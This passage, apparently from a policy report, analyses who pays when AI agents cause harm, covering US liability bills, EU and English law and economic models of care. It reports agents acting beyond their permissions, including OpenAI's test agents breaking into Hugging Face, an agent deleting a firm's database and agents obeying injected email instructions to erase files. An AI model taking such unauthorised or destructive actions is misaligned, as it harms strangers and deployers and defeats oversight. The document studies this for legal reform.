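Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in early October 2026. According to Graham, it would make both operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. An operator is roughly what earlier sections call a deployer.

The bill's standard of fault matters a great deal. When Hawley announced his plans, Roll Call reported that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc describes the bill as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which sounds close to negligence. OpenAI could rely on its explanation that the people in charge had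 not understood the warnings if the standard were recklessness, but that would help it much less under a reasonableness standard, because a careful company would have made sure the warnings reached them.

An operator would still be liable only for recklessness. A business that carelessly gave an agent too much access would probably not be liable under the bill, although a victim could try an ordinary negligence claim. The distinction between operators and developers makes some sense for hacking, since a developer knows much more than its customers about whether a model can break into other systems. It makes less sense when the operator is a large company that has switched off the developer's safeguards, but a court might well call that reckless.

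Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability would close the gap that worries Weil.

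In the invented example, suppose the agent damages a stranger's system by breaking into it, and a court considers the $4,000 confirmation step a reasonable safeguard. A developer that omits the step would have to pay under either proposal, with an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If the developer adds the step, the expected loss falls to $5,000, which the stranger bears under the Hawley–Murphy bill and the developer bears under Trahan's draft.

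Trahan's approach would also simplify a trial. The hospital in the earlier example would have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but it would not need experts to explain how a careful AI laboratory monitors its tests. However, a developer could have to pay for harm that a customer caused by removing safeguards, unless the final law let the developer recover the money from that customer.

Neither proposal covers everything. The Hawley–Murphy bill concerns hacking, so it would probably not help a firm like PocketOS, whose agent used the firm's own key, or someone arrested because of a false tip to the police. Trahan's draft appears to cover a wider range of harm, but how much it would help Hugging Face depends on whether it lets victims recover purely financial losses. The AI LEAD Act, discussed earlier, is broader than the Hawley–Murphy bill because it covers AI products in general.

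### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has argued for liability instead of regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

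The administration has also made demands without a clear basis in liability law. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, but it did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to do so. In late September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", but victims cannot enforce them. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, argued at the September hearing that voluntary commitments were not enough.

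Preferring lawsuits is reasonable only if victims can win them. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against "contributing to any harm". Existing law may also fail to compensate a company like Hugging Face even when the developer was careless. Trahan's draft would achieve the aim Bessent stated to Congress better than the existing law he wants to rely on.

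### Would federal preemption block state lawsuits?

Nearly all the tort claims discussed here arise under state law, which Congress can override (preempt). In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee, courts could treat lawsuits as a form of regulation, in which case the moratorium would block even wrongful death claims. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill containing it.

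The warning had a sound basis, because small differences in a statute's wording can decide whether a victim can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart treatment and injured him. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the maker under state tort law, because federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for approved devices, and a duty enforced by damages was such a requirement. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a widower sue the maker of a boat engine whose propeller had killed his wife, partly because the federal statute overrode only "a law or regulation" and expressly preserved common-law liability.

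In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

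Ordinary negligence law should survive that wording because it applies to everyone. A state statute that made AI developers strictly liable would be much more likely to be preempted. AB 316 falls between the two because it names AI but only limits what a defendant may argue after someone has been harmed. A developer sued over an accident during training or testing would have the best chance of persuading a court that the claim was really about development. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves state tort claims.

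Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included something similar in her draft bill, the Trump America AI Act. According to a summary from her office, it would leave in place any "generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would also require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and would override certain state AI rules. A victim could probably still bring a negligence claim under state law.

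The Hawley–Murphy bill will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next one. Several senators from both parties backed civil and criminal liability at the September hearing, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and two Republicans at the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, put more emphasis on staying ahead of China.

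The Hawley–Murphy bill probably has the better chance of passing because it already has a Republican sponsor and would spare careful developers from liability. Strict liability might pass if developers accepted it in exchange for a single set of national rules. Trahan is well placed to propose that trade because she has put her name to drafts of both.

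## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom allocate the loss?

Strict liability for software is about to become law across much of Europe, while Congress is still debating it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes the manufacturer of a defective program pay for certain harm even if the manufacturer took care. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face or PocketOS. English law has no equivalent for software, so a victim usually has to prove negligence or a breach of contract.

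### When the EU rules start

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that the 27 member states must have in force by that date. In Germany, the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from that day, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria is late, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that consultation on its law closed on 12 November and that parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. Until Austria acts, its courts will have to apply the old statute, because a victim can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. The EU has postponed a core part of its AI Act, but not this deadline.

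Products already on sale stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a substantial modification brings such a product under the new rules, even if the change is made through an update. A coding agent now on sale would probably come under the new rules if it gained the ability to make payments, because that would create a risk its developer had not originally assessed.

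### Whom a victim can sue

Under the directive, software is a product however the customer receives it, so it covers both Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's computers. The Cyber Resilience Act probably covers only Claude Code. Information is not a product under the directive, so a skill that consists only of written instructions may fall outside it.

The main defendant is the manufacturer. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, this includes a business that sells an agent under its own brand. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use. A model developer could be liable on this basis alongside the agent's developer, and the victim could collect the full amount from either.

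If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

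An online marketplace is treated like a distributor if it lets consumers buy from traders and leads the average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader it controls, is the seller. A free registry such as ClawHub would seldom meet both conditions.

These rules work better for shipped goods than for downloaded software. An American start-up that sells an agent from its own website may have no importer, representative or warehouse in Europe. A European victim could still sue the start-up, but might have to enforce the judgment in the United States.

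### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike in many American states, the claimant doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design. A better product on the market does not prove a defect by itself, so a rival agent's confirmation step would be useful evidence but not enough to win.

The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide the courts, rule out several arguments developers might make. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, so a developer can't simply blame a user who clicked "approve" without reading. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

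The recital on unexpected behaviour could help with the hardest case in American design law, in which nobody can explain the agent's conduct or train it away. But it appears in a passage about products that learn or acquire new features after sale, and the matching article refers only to those products. A developer could argue that its agent falls outside this wording because the model stopped learning before release. The victim's best answer would be that the agent still acquires new features whenever someone adds an extension.

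Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Consumers could reasonably expect that a stranger's email can't make an agent erase their files, even though they can't expect the agent to be immune to prompt injection.

### Updates and extensions

Under the directive, the maker of a kettle can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. A software maker can't use that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, as the developers of most commercial agents can. A developer would therefore be liable for an update that made a safe agent dangerous. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to issue updates, but they are liable for harm caused by the lack of a necessary security update, unless the owner failed to install one that was available.

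Control also determines who is liable for extensions. In an example from the recitals, a television is advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. The television's maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker. But a manufacturer is not responsible for a component merely because it made a connection possible or recommended a brand. An agent developer would resemble the television maker if it advertised a payment connector as part of its product, but not if it merely supported the Model Context Protocol.

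A manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component can agree not to seek repayment from the firm if the component causes harm. Such an agreement could protect a small commercial extension author from a claim by a large agent developer, but not from a claim by the victim. Open-source volunteers don't need such an agreement, because the directive exempts them.

### How a victim proves the case

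The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Many European courts give parties fewer rights to see each other's documents than American courts do. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a developer might have to turn raw logs into something a judge can follow. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

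The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, that might apply to an agent without the secure default settings that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. A third presumption covers an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. If an agent asked to sort holiday photographs into folders erased them all, that would look like an obvious malfunction. It would be less obvious if the agent had been told to free up some space.

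Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that kind of defect. In technically complex cases, the court also presumes the defect or the causal link if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

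How much this helps claimants will vary by country, because the directive does not define "likely". National courts often require a high degree of probability, and where they do, the change could be large. Irish courts already require only that something be more probable than not, so an Irish claimant may gain little.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot use this defence merely because it did not know about the defect.

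This defence looks weak for most agent accidents. Researchers have published many examples of agents deleting data or obeying strangers. Prompt injection is well known, and the defence depends on whether anyone could discover a defect, even if it is incurable. The defence would better suit a new kind of failure that no laboratory had seen. Even then, a developer that still controlled the agent through updates would probably lose the defence once the failure became known.

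Member states may also restrict the defence. They can keep existing restrictions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can introduce new ones for specific types of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could therefore try to make the developers of agents liable even for undiscoverable defects.

### Why the attacker's share doesn't count

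When a defect and an outsider's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. The European Parliament and Council justify this as consumer protection and give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. Without this rule, manufacturers could avoid most of their liability for poor security, because most security flaws do no harm until an attacker uses them.

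Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a consumer's agent follows it and erases files that cost €2,000 to restore. If the agent was defective, its developer owes the whole €2,000, even if the attacker was far more to blame. The developer can try to recover the money from the attacker, but bears the loss if it never finds them. A court could reduce the award if the consumer was also at fault, for example to €1,500 if it held the consumer 25% responsible for ignoring a security update.

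Under the rule, a developer is liable for a successful attack only if the victim shows, or the court presumes, that the agent was less safe than the public could expect.

### Which losses count?

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but with large exceptions:

| Loss caused by an agent | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A consumer's family photographs | Yes, unless the consumer can restore them at no cost |
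| The database in the invented example | No, because the claimant is a company and the data is professional |
| A freelance designer's laptop, used for work and at home | Yes, if the laptop itself is damaged |
| The designer's client files | No, because the designer uses them for work |
| An expensive conference sponsorship that the user never wanted | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The rules treat the designer oddly. Damage to a laptop is covered unless the owner uses it only for work, but data used for work is excluded even if its owner also uses it privately. The European Parliament and Council say they wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The concern is understandable because so many people keep work files at home, but a coding agent's most likely mistake is destroying data.

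The directive covers the cost of restoring the family photographs. If nobody can restore them, compensation may be small, because they may have little market value and compensation for distress depends on national law. However, the manufacturer can't limit its liability by contract, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's old consumer terms could not defeat this claim. National law can't cap the liability either. Januschewsky adds that claimants will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile.

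ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear the losses caused by the bank's AI agent. The directive would not help a European customer who lost only money, and it would not have helped the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have applied to harm caused by any AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* explains. Companies as well as consumers could have brought claims under it, including against deployers.

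The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved that the defendant broke a relevant duty of care, courts could also, in some cases, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. For example, a victim who proved that a deployer had ignored the instructions for supervising an agent might not have had to prove that proper supervision would have prevented the agent's harmful action.

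The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports a different explanation from Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who said in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the law but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Both explanations may be true, since a proposal without enough support is easy to drop.

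Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the law back, particularly since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, replies that it allows fines on companies without compensating victims.

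Benifei is right about compensation, but the withdrawn proposal would have done little for a firm whose database an agent had deleted. A log often shows what the agent did. The harder questions are whether anyone was careless and whether the law allows compensation for that kind of loss, and the proposal left both largely to national law. It would have been more useful where the AI system's role was hidden, as when an automated system rejects a job applicant.

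### European deployers

A business that merely runs someone else's agent is not its manufacturer, so the Product Liability Directive does not make it liable. It can become a manufacturer by putting its own name on the agent, or by substantially modifying it and then supplying it to others or putting it into service. Otherwise, a victim's claim against the business must rely on a contract or on national fault law, which the directive leaves in place.

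The result then depends on the country. Germany's main fault provision, section 823 of its Civil Code, protects a list of interests such as health and property, which does not cover purely financial loss. France's general rule, article 1240 of its Civil Code, has no such list. If a deployer's carelessness let an agent take a stranger's online shop offline for a day without damaging anything, the shop would have a better chance of recovering its lost sales in France. In both countries, the shop would normally have to prove the deployer's fault without the presumptions that consumers now have against manufacturers.

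### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

Since Britain has left the EU, the new directive does not apply in England. In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out the existing English law for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Their statement does not bind courts, but a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, so judges will probably take it seriously. The statement covers unintended harm. According to Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the starting point is that the victim usually bears the loss if nobody was at fault and no contract allocates the loss differently.

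According to the statement, it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* says that much would depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was, and how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it. Testing whether the kind of act was foreseeable helps victims, because an accidental deletion is foreseeable even if the steps leading to it are not.

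A&O Shearman points to a less encouraging passage in the statement, which accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops. The two passages are hard to reconcile. A court could reconcile them by defining the foreseeable danger broadly, but the statement cannot guarantee that courts will.

Liability would probably fall mainly on agent developers and deployers. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users and the developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman places application developers in a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to their customers but unable to recover the money from the model's developer.

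The statement also suggests that a developer that has issued updates to reduce a danger may be more likely to owe a duty of care, which could discourage developers from issuing them. The EU rule is better on this point, because a manufacturer that can supply updates is considered to have control whether or not it has issued any.

Some deployers can be liable without being careless, because they owe a duty they cannot delegate. A hospital may have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool even if the hospital took all reasonable steps. It may then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. Most businesses that run coding agents do not owe strangers such a duty.

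### Shared fault and causation in England

An English court can reduce the damages if the victim was also careless, but it cannot refuse them completely. Pinsent Masons' examples of such carelessness include a user who ignores instructions or fails to step in when errors first appear.

The final statement also discusses cases in which several parties' breaches of duty contributed to a single harm, but none was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) explains that a claimant may need to show only that a defendant's breach materially contributed to the damage. This could help a claimant whose server was wiped through a combination of a weak default setting, a careless deployer and a confusing extension. If a defendant kept poor records, the court may also draw inferences in the claimant's favour, which gives developers and deployers a reason to keep good logs.

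English law is more lenient than the EU directive toward developers whose systems criminals misuse. According to the statement, these developers are unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. That reasoning fits cases where a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write malicious code. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because the developer may have been able to limit the damage.

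### Britain's older product statute

Britain has strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Someone injured by a household robot can use the Act, but someone whose photographs are erased by an agent supplied purely as software probably can't. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how product liability law treats pure software.

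Until the law changes, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers a narrower remedy. They can claim from a trader whose digital content damages their device or other digital content, if reasonable care and skill would have prevented damage of that kind. They need a contract with the trader, and it may be unclear whether an agent that runs remotely is digital content or a service.

Parliament has given more protection to the victims of self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must generally compensate the victim, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Interface also cites the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for how the car drives in self-driving mode and makes the company behind the system responsible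 instead. No British statute gives similar protection to businesses and people harmed by software agents.

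## Which liability rule gives each party the best reason to take care?

Economists compare liability rules, such as the EU's strict liability and English negligence, by how each would change people's behaviour before an accident. For AI agents, the rule that gives the best reason to take care depends heavily on whose system the agent damages.

### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a judge, set out much of this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wrote that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce "the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents" (quoted in Posner, 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*).

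Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if one happens. The aim is to minimise x + p(x)L. In the invented example, that total is $20,000 a year with no precautions and $9,000 with the confirmation step. The Hand formula uses the same arithmetic to judge a single precaution.

Often both sides can take care. If the deployer spends y on a backup, which reduces the loss from a deletion but not the chance of one, the aim is to minimise the total cost, x + y + p(x)L(y). For the firm's own database, the backup alone gives the lowest total, $5,000, compared with $7,500 for both precautions.

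Calabresi wanted the law to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. That party is the deployer when an agent puts the deployer's own database at risk, and the developer when it puts a stranger's system at risk. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes his proposal as replacing fault with simpler strict liability rules aimed at that party. Posner, a judge and another founder of law and economics, agrees that it is useful to look for the cheapest avoider, but complains that Calabresi called the fault system "absurd" without studying how it worked or settling on a replacement.

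### Four rules for the firm's own database

Assume at first that both companies know the figures, courts make no mistakes, lawsuits are free and damages cover the whole loss. Assume also that the companies' contract doesn't mention deletions. Four possible rules then lead to these results:

| Rule | Developer's choice | Deployer's choice | Developer's yearly cost | Deployer's yearly cost | Total |
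|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No step | Backup | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Negligence | No step | Backup | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict developer liability | Confirmation step | No backup | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Strict liability with a defence for the deployer's carelessness | No step | Backup | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

If the developer is not liable, the deployer bears the loss from every deletion, so it pays $3,000 for a backup to avoid $18,000 of expected loss. A negligence rule leads to the same result, because once a sensible deployer keeps a backup, the confirmation step costs more than it saves, and a court that knew this would not find the developer careless for omitting it.

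Under plain strict liability, the deployer gets full compensation whether or not it keeps a backup, so it doesn't spend the $3,000 on one. The developer then adds the confirmation step because $9,000 is less than $20,000. Both companies have acted sensibly, but they have used the more expensive precaution.

Under a defence of contributory negligence, a deployer that keeps no backup loses its claim, so it keeps one, and the developer pays only for the smaller loss that remains. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that, in general, both sides take proper care under negligence and under strict liability with this defence, if courts set the right standard of care.

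A defence that merely reduces the award has to reduce it by enough to make precautions worthwhile. If a firm with no backup expected to lose only 10% of its damages, it would skip the backup, because it would bear $2,000 a year to save $3,000. The total would then go back up to $9,000.

### The stranger's system

When the agent threatens a stranger's system, the deployer's backup doesn't help and the stranger can do nothing. Only the developer's decision matters:

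| Rule | Developer's choice | Developer's yearly cost | Stranger's yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No step | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Negligence | Confirmation step | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Strict developer liability | Confirmation step | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |

No liability is now by far the worst rule, though it tied for best when the firm's own data was at risk. Plain strict liability, previously the worst, now ties for best because there is no backup for it to discourage.

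If developers could use the deployer's carelessness as a defence against the injured stranger's claim, one that expected careless customers could omit the confirmation step and owe nothing. The deployer's carelessness should instead affect how the two companies split the bill after the stranger has been paid.

### How carefully and how often

Negligence and strict liability produce the same precautions in the stranger's case but different amounts of risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity, which is how much of something people do. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers owe nothing for those accidents, so fares don't include the cost and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the injuries and people take fewer taxis.

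Suppose businesses run z agents and gain b(z) from them. If each agent requires spending x on care and causes expected harm p(x)L, society's net gain is b(z) − z(x + p(x)L). Under strict liability, the developer pays both x and p(x)L and passes them on to its customers, who then face the full cost. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only x, so businesses keep adding agents until the benefit of one more falls to x.

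In the example, x is $4,000 and the full cost is $9,000. Suppose a firm would gain $7,000 a year, after its other expenses, from letting an agent work unattended where it could damage strangers' systems. Under negligence, the price rises by $4,000 and the firm goes ahead, even though this costs society $2,000 more than the benefit. Strict liability raises the price by $9,000, so the firm finds another way to do the work.

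Courts could ask whether a firm should have used an agent at all, but they seldom have enough information to judge how much of an activity is reasonable. Shavell shows that a court can partly compensate by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, because the extra expense also discourages the activity.

Strict liability has a matching weakness when victims control how often they face the risk. In Shavell's example of a power mower, if the manufacturer pays for every accident, the owner has no financial reason to mow less often, even if the owner must mow carefully. Likewise, a deployer who is compensated for every loss might give an agent far too many risky jobs. To control both sides' activity, the law would have to make each side bear the whole loss, and no liability rule can do that. Developers can reduce this problem by charging per task, which mower makers can't easily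 do. The problem is also smaller when the victims are strangers, because they usually only keep a server online, and there is no reason to discourage that.

The same reasoning covers precautions that courts can't easily judge. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm that might replace its old crane under strict liability. For agents, the most important such precaution is probably research into better safeguards. A court can blame a developer for omitting a known safeguard, but it will rarely blame a developer for failing to invent a better one. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident that still happens, so it has a reason to fund the research.

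### Mistakes and legal costs

These results depend on courts and companies having good information. Suppose a court requires the confirmation step in every agent because many customers have no backup, without considering whether a particular customer should have kept one. The developer adds the step to avoid liability. An informed deployer keeps its backup as well because it still bears any remaining loss, so the total cost is $7,500 instead of $5,000.

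Uncertainty about the legal standard can distort how much care companies take, according to work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee cited in Shavell's 2008 survey. Companies sometimes spend too much to avoid being wrongly found negligent. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. Adding a defence brings back part of the problem because the court must then judge the deployer's care.

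Negligence also has an advantage when strangers often fail to sue or can't prove their case. Under negligence, the developer in the example will add the confirmation step if strangers recover damages more than 20% of the time, because the step frees it from all liability. Under strict liability, they would have to recover damages about 27% of the time, because the step only reduces the developer's liability. However, they should recover damages more often under strict liability because they have less to prove.

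The results change more when the deployer underestimates the risk. Suppose it believes the yearly chance of a deletion is 0.2% when it is really 2%. It expects to lose only $2,000 a year, so it doesn't buy a $3,000 backup. The total cost is then $20,000 under no liability and under a negligence rule that assumes customers keep backups. It is also $20,000 under strict liability with a complete defence, because the developer knows that a customer without backups can't claim. Under plain strict liability, which did worst when everyone was informed, the total is only $9,000.

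A partial defence works well whether or not the customer is informed. If having no backup reduced the award by 40%, an informed firm would keep a backup, since it would otherwise bear $8,000 a year. An uninformed firm would not, but its developer would still be liable for 60% of the loss and so would add the confirmation step. The totals would be $5,000 with an informed firm and $9,000 with an uninformed one, matching the best of the four rules in each case. This is a good reason to reduce a careless deployer's claim instead of rejecting it.

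Each company may also know the risk but not what the other is doing about it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows the other's cost of taking care. Because either party's care protects both from liability, each is tempted to rely on the other, and together they take too little care. For example, a developer might assume that customers have backups, while a customer assumes that the agent asks before deleting.

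Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that fines for failing to take a precaution work better than liability in such cases, because they apply even if no accident happens. But they assume the parties can't talk to each other. A developer can tell its customers exactly what its agent does by default, and the law could require it to.

Lawsuits are also expensive. According to estimates in Shavell's survey, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, when the harm is to the firm's own database, strict liability with a defence would cost another $2,000 a year to move $2,000 of loss from the deployer to the developer. The parties would take the same precautions as with no liability, and insurance could spread the loss more cheaply.

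For the stranger's system, legal costs could add $5,000 to the $9,000 total under strict liability. Negligence would be cheaper if nobody sued careful developers, as the theory assumes. But strangers would often have to sue to find out whether the developer had been careful, and arguing about care makes each case more expensive. Shavell considers it unclear which rule costs less to run.

### When the legal rule stops mattering

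Companies that can bargain easily can often correct the effects of a bad liability rule themselves, a point associated with the economist Ronald Coase. For example, plain strict liability for the firm's own database leads to the more expensive precaution. The developer could offer a $5,000 discount to any customer that keeps a backup, and then drop the confirmation step. The customer would gain $2,000 after paying for the backup. Before the discount, the developer's costs would fall from $9,000 to $2,000, so it would still gain $2,000 after giving the discount. The legal rule would affect how the companies divide the money but not which precaution they use.

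Competition can achieve something similar without negotiation if customers know each product's risk. In Shavell's example, diners who know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning count it as part of the price of a meal, so a dirty restaurant has to improve or lose business. A small firm choosing a coding agent is often more like Akerlof's used-car buyer, because it can't easily test how the agent behaves when a credential fails.

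Strangers can't bargain in advance because nobody knows who they will be. OpenAI could not have negotiated with Hugging Face over the risk of its test, since neither company expected the agents to reach Hugging Face. A developer and a deployer can also agree to save money at a stranger's expense. If neither were liable to strangers, both would willingly skip a $4,000 precaution that protects only other people.

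If the law makes the developer liable to strangers, an indemnity may move the cost to the deployer. This doesn't necessarily weaken safety, because a deployer that understood the risk would pay $4,000 for the confirmation step to avoid $15,000 of expected loss. The arrangement fails if the deployer doesn't understand the risk or can't pay for it, which is most likely with small customers on standard terms.

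### Strict liability and the Future of Life Institute's bill

David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in 2014 for strict liability when a self-driving car causes an accident that nobody can explain. He thought manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices and a predictable rule might help innovation. Gabriel Weil would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. He worries that courts in negligence cases would focus on whether engineers missed a particular precaution, which Shavell would class as a question of care, and ignore whether the company should have built such an unpredictable system at all, which Shavell would class as a question of activity.

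Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, favour strict or no-fault schemes because it can be impossible to separate a person's contributions from an AI system's. Porcaro (2026), responding to OpenAI's intrusions in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that nobody can eliminate the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

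The most detailed proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the non-profit wrote for American states. It would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
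- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

The bill would cover a developer that controlled a general-purpose model capable of such harm and had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that each state could change. Each covered developer that contributed to a model would be liable for the full amount, and the developers could then divide it among themselves. They could not use the model's autonomy as a defense, limit their liability by contract or make their customers indemnify them. The bill would exempt universities, deployers and businesses that build agents on someone else's model, but only from liability under the bill, so a careless deployer could still face a negligence claim.

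The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that liability would make developers work on safety before release. In a companion bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls frontier developers "best positioned to prevent harm", which amounts to calling them the cheapest cost avoider. That is true for the stranger's system in the example but not for the firm's own database, where a backup works better than anything the developer can do.

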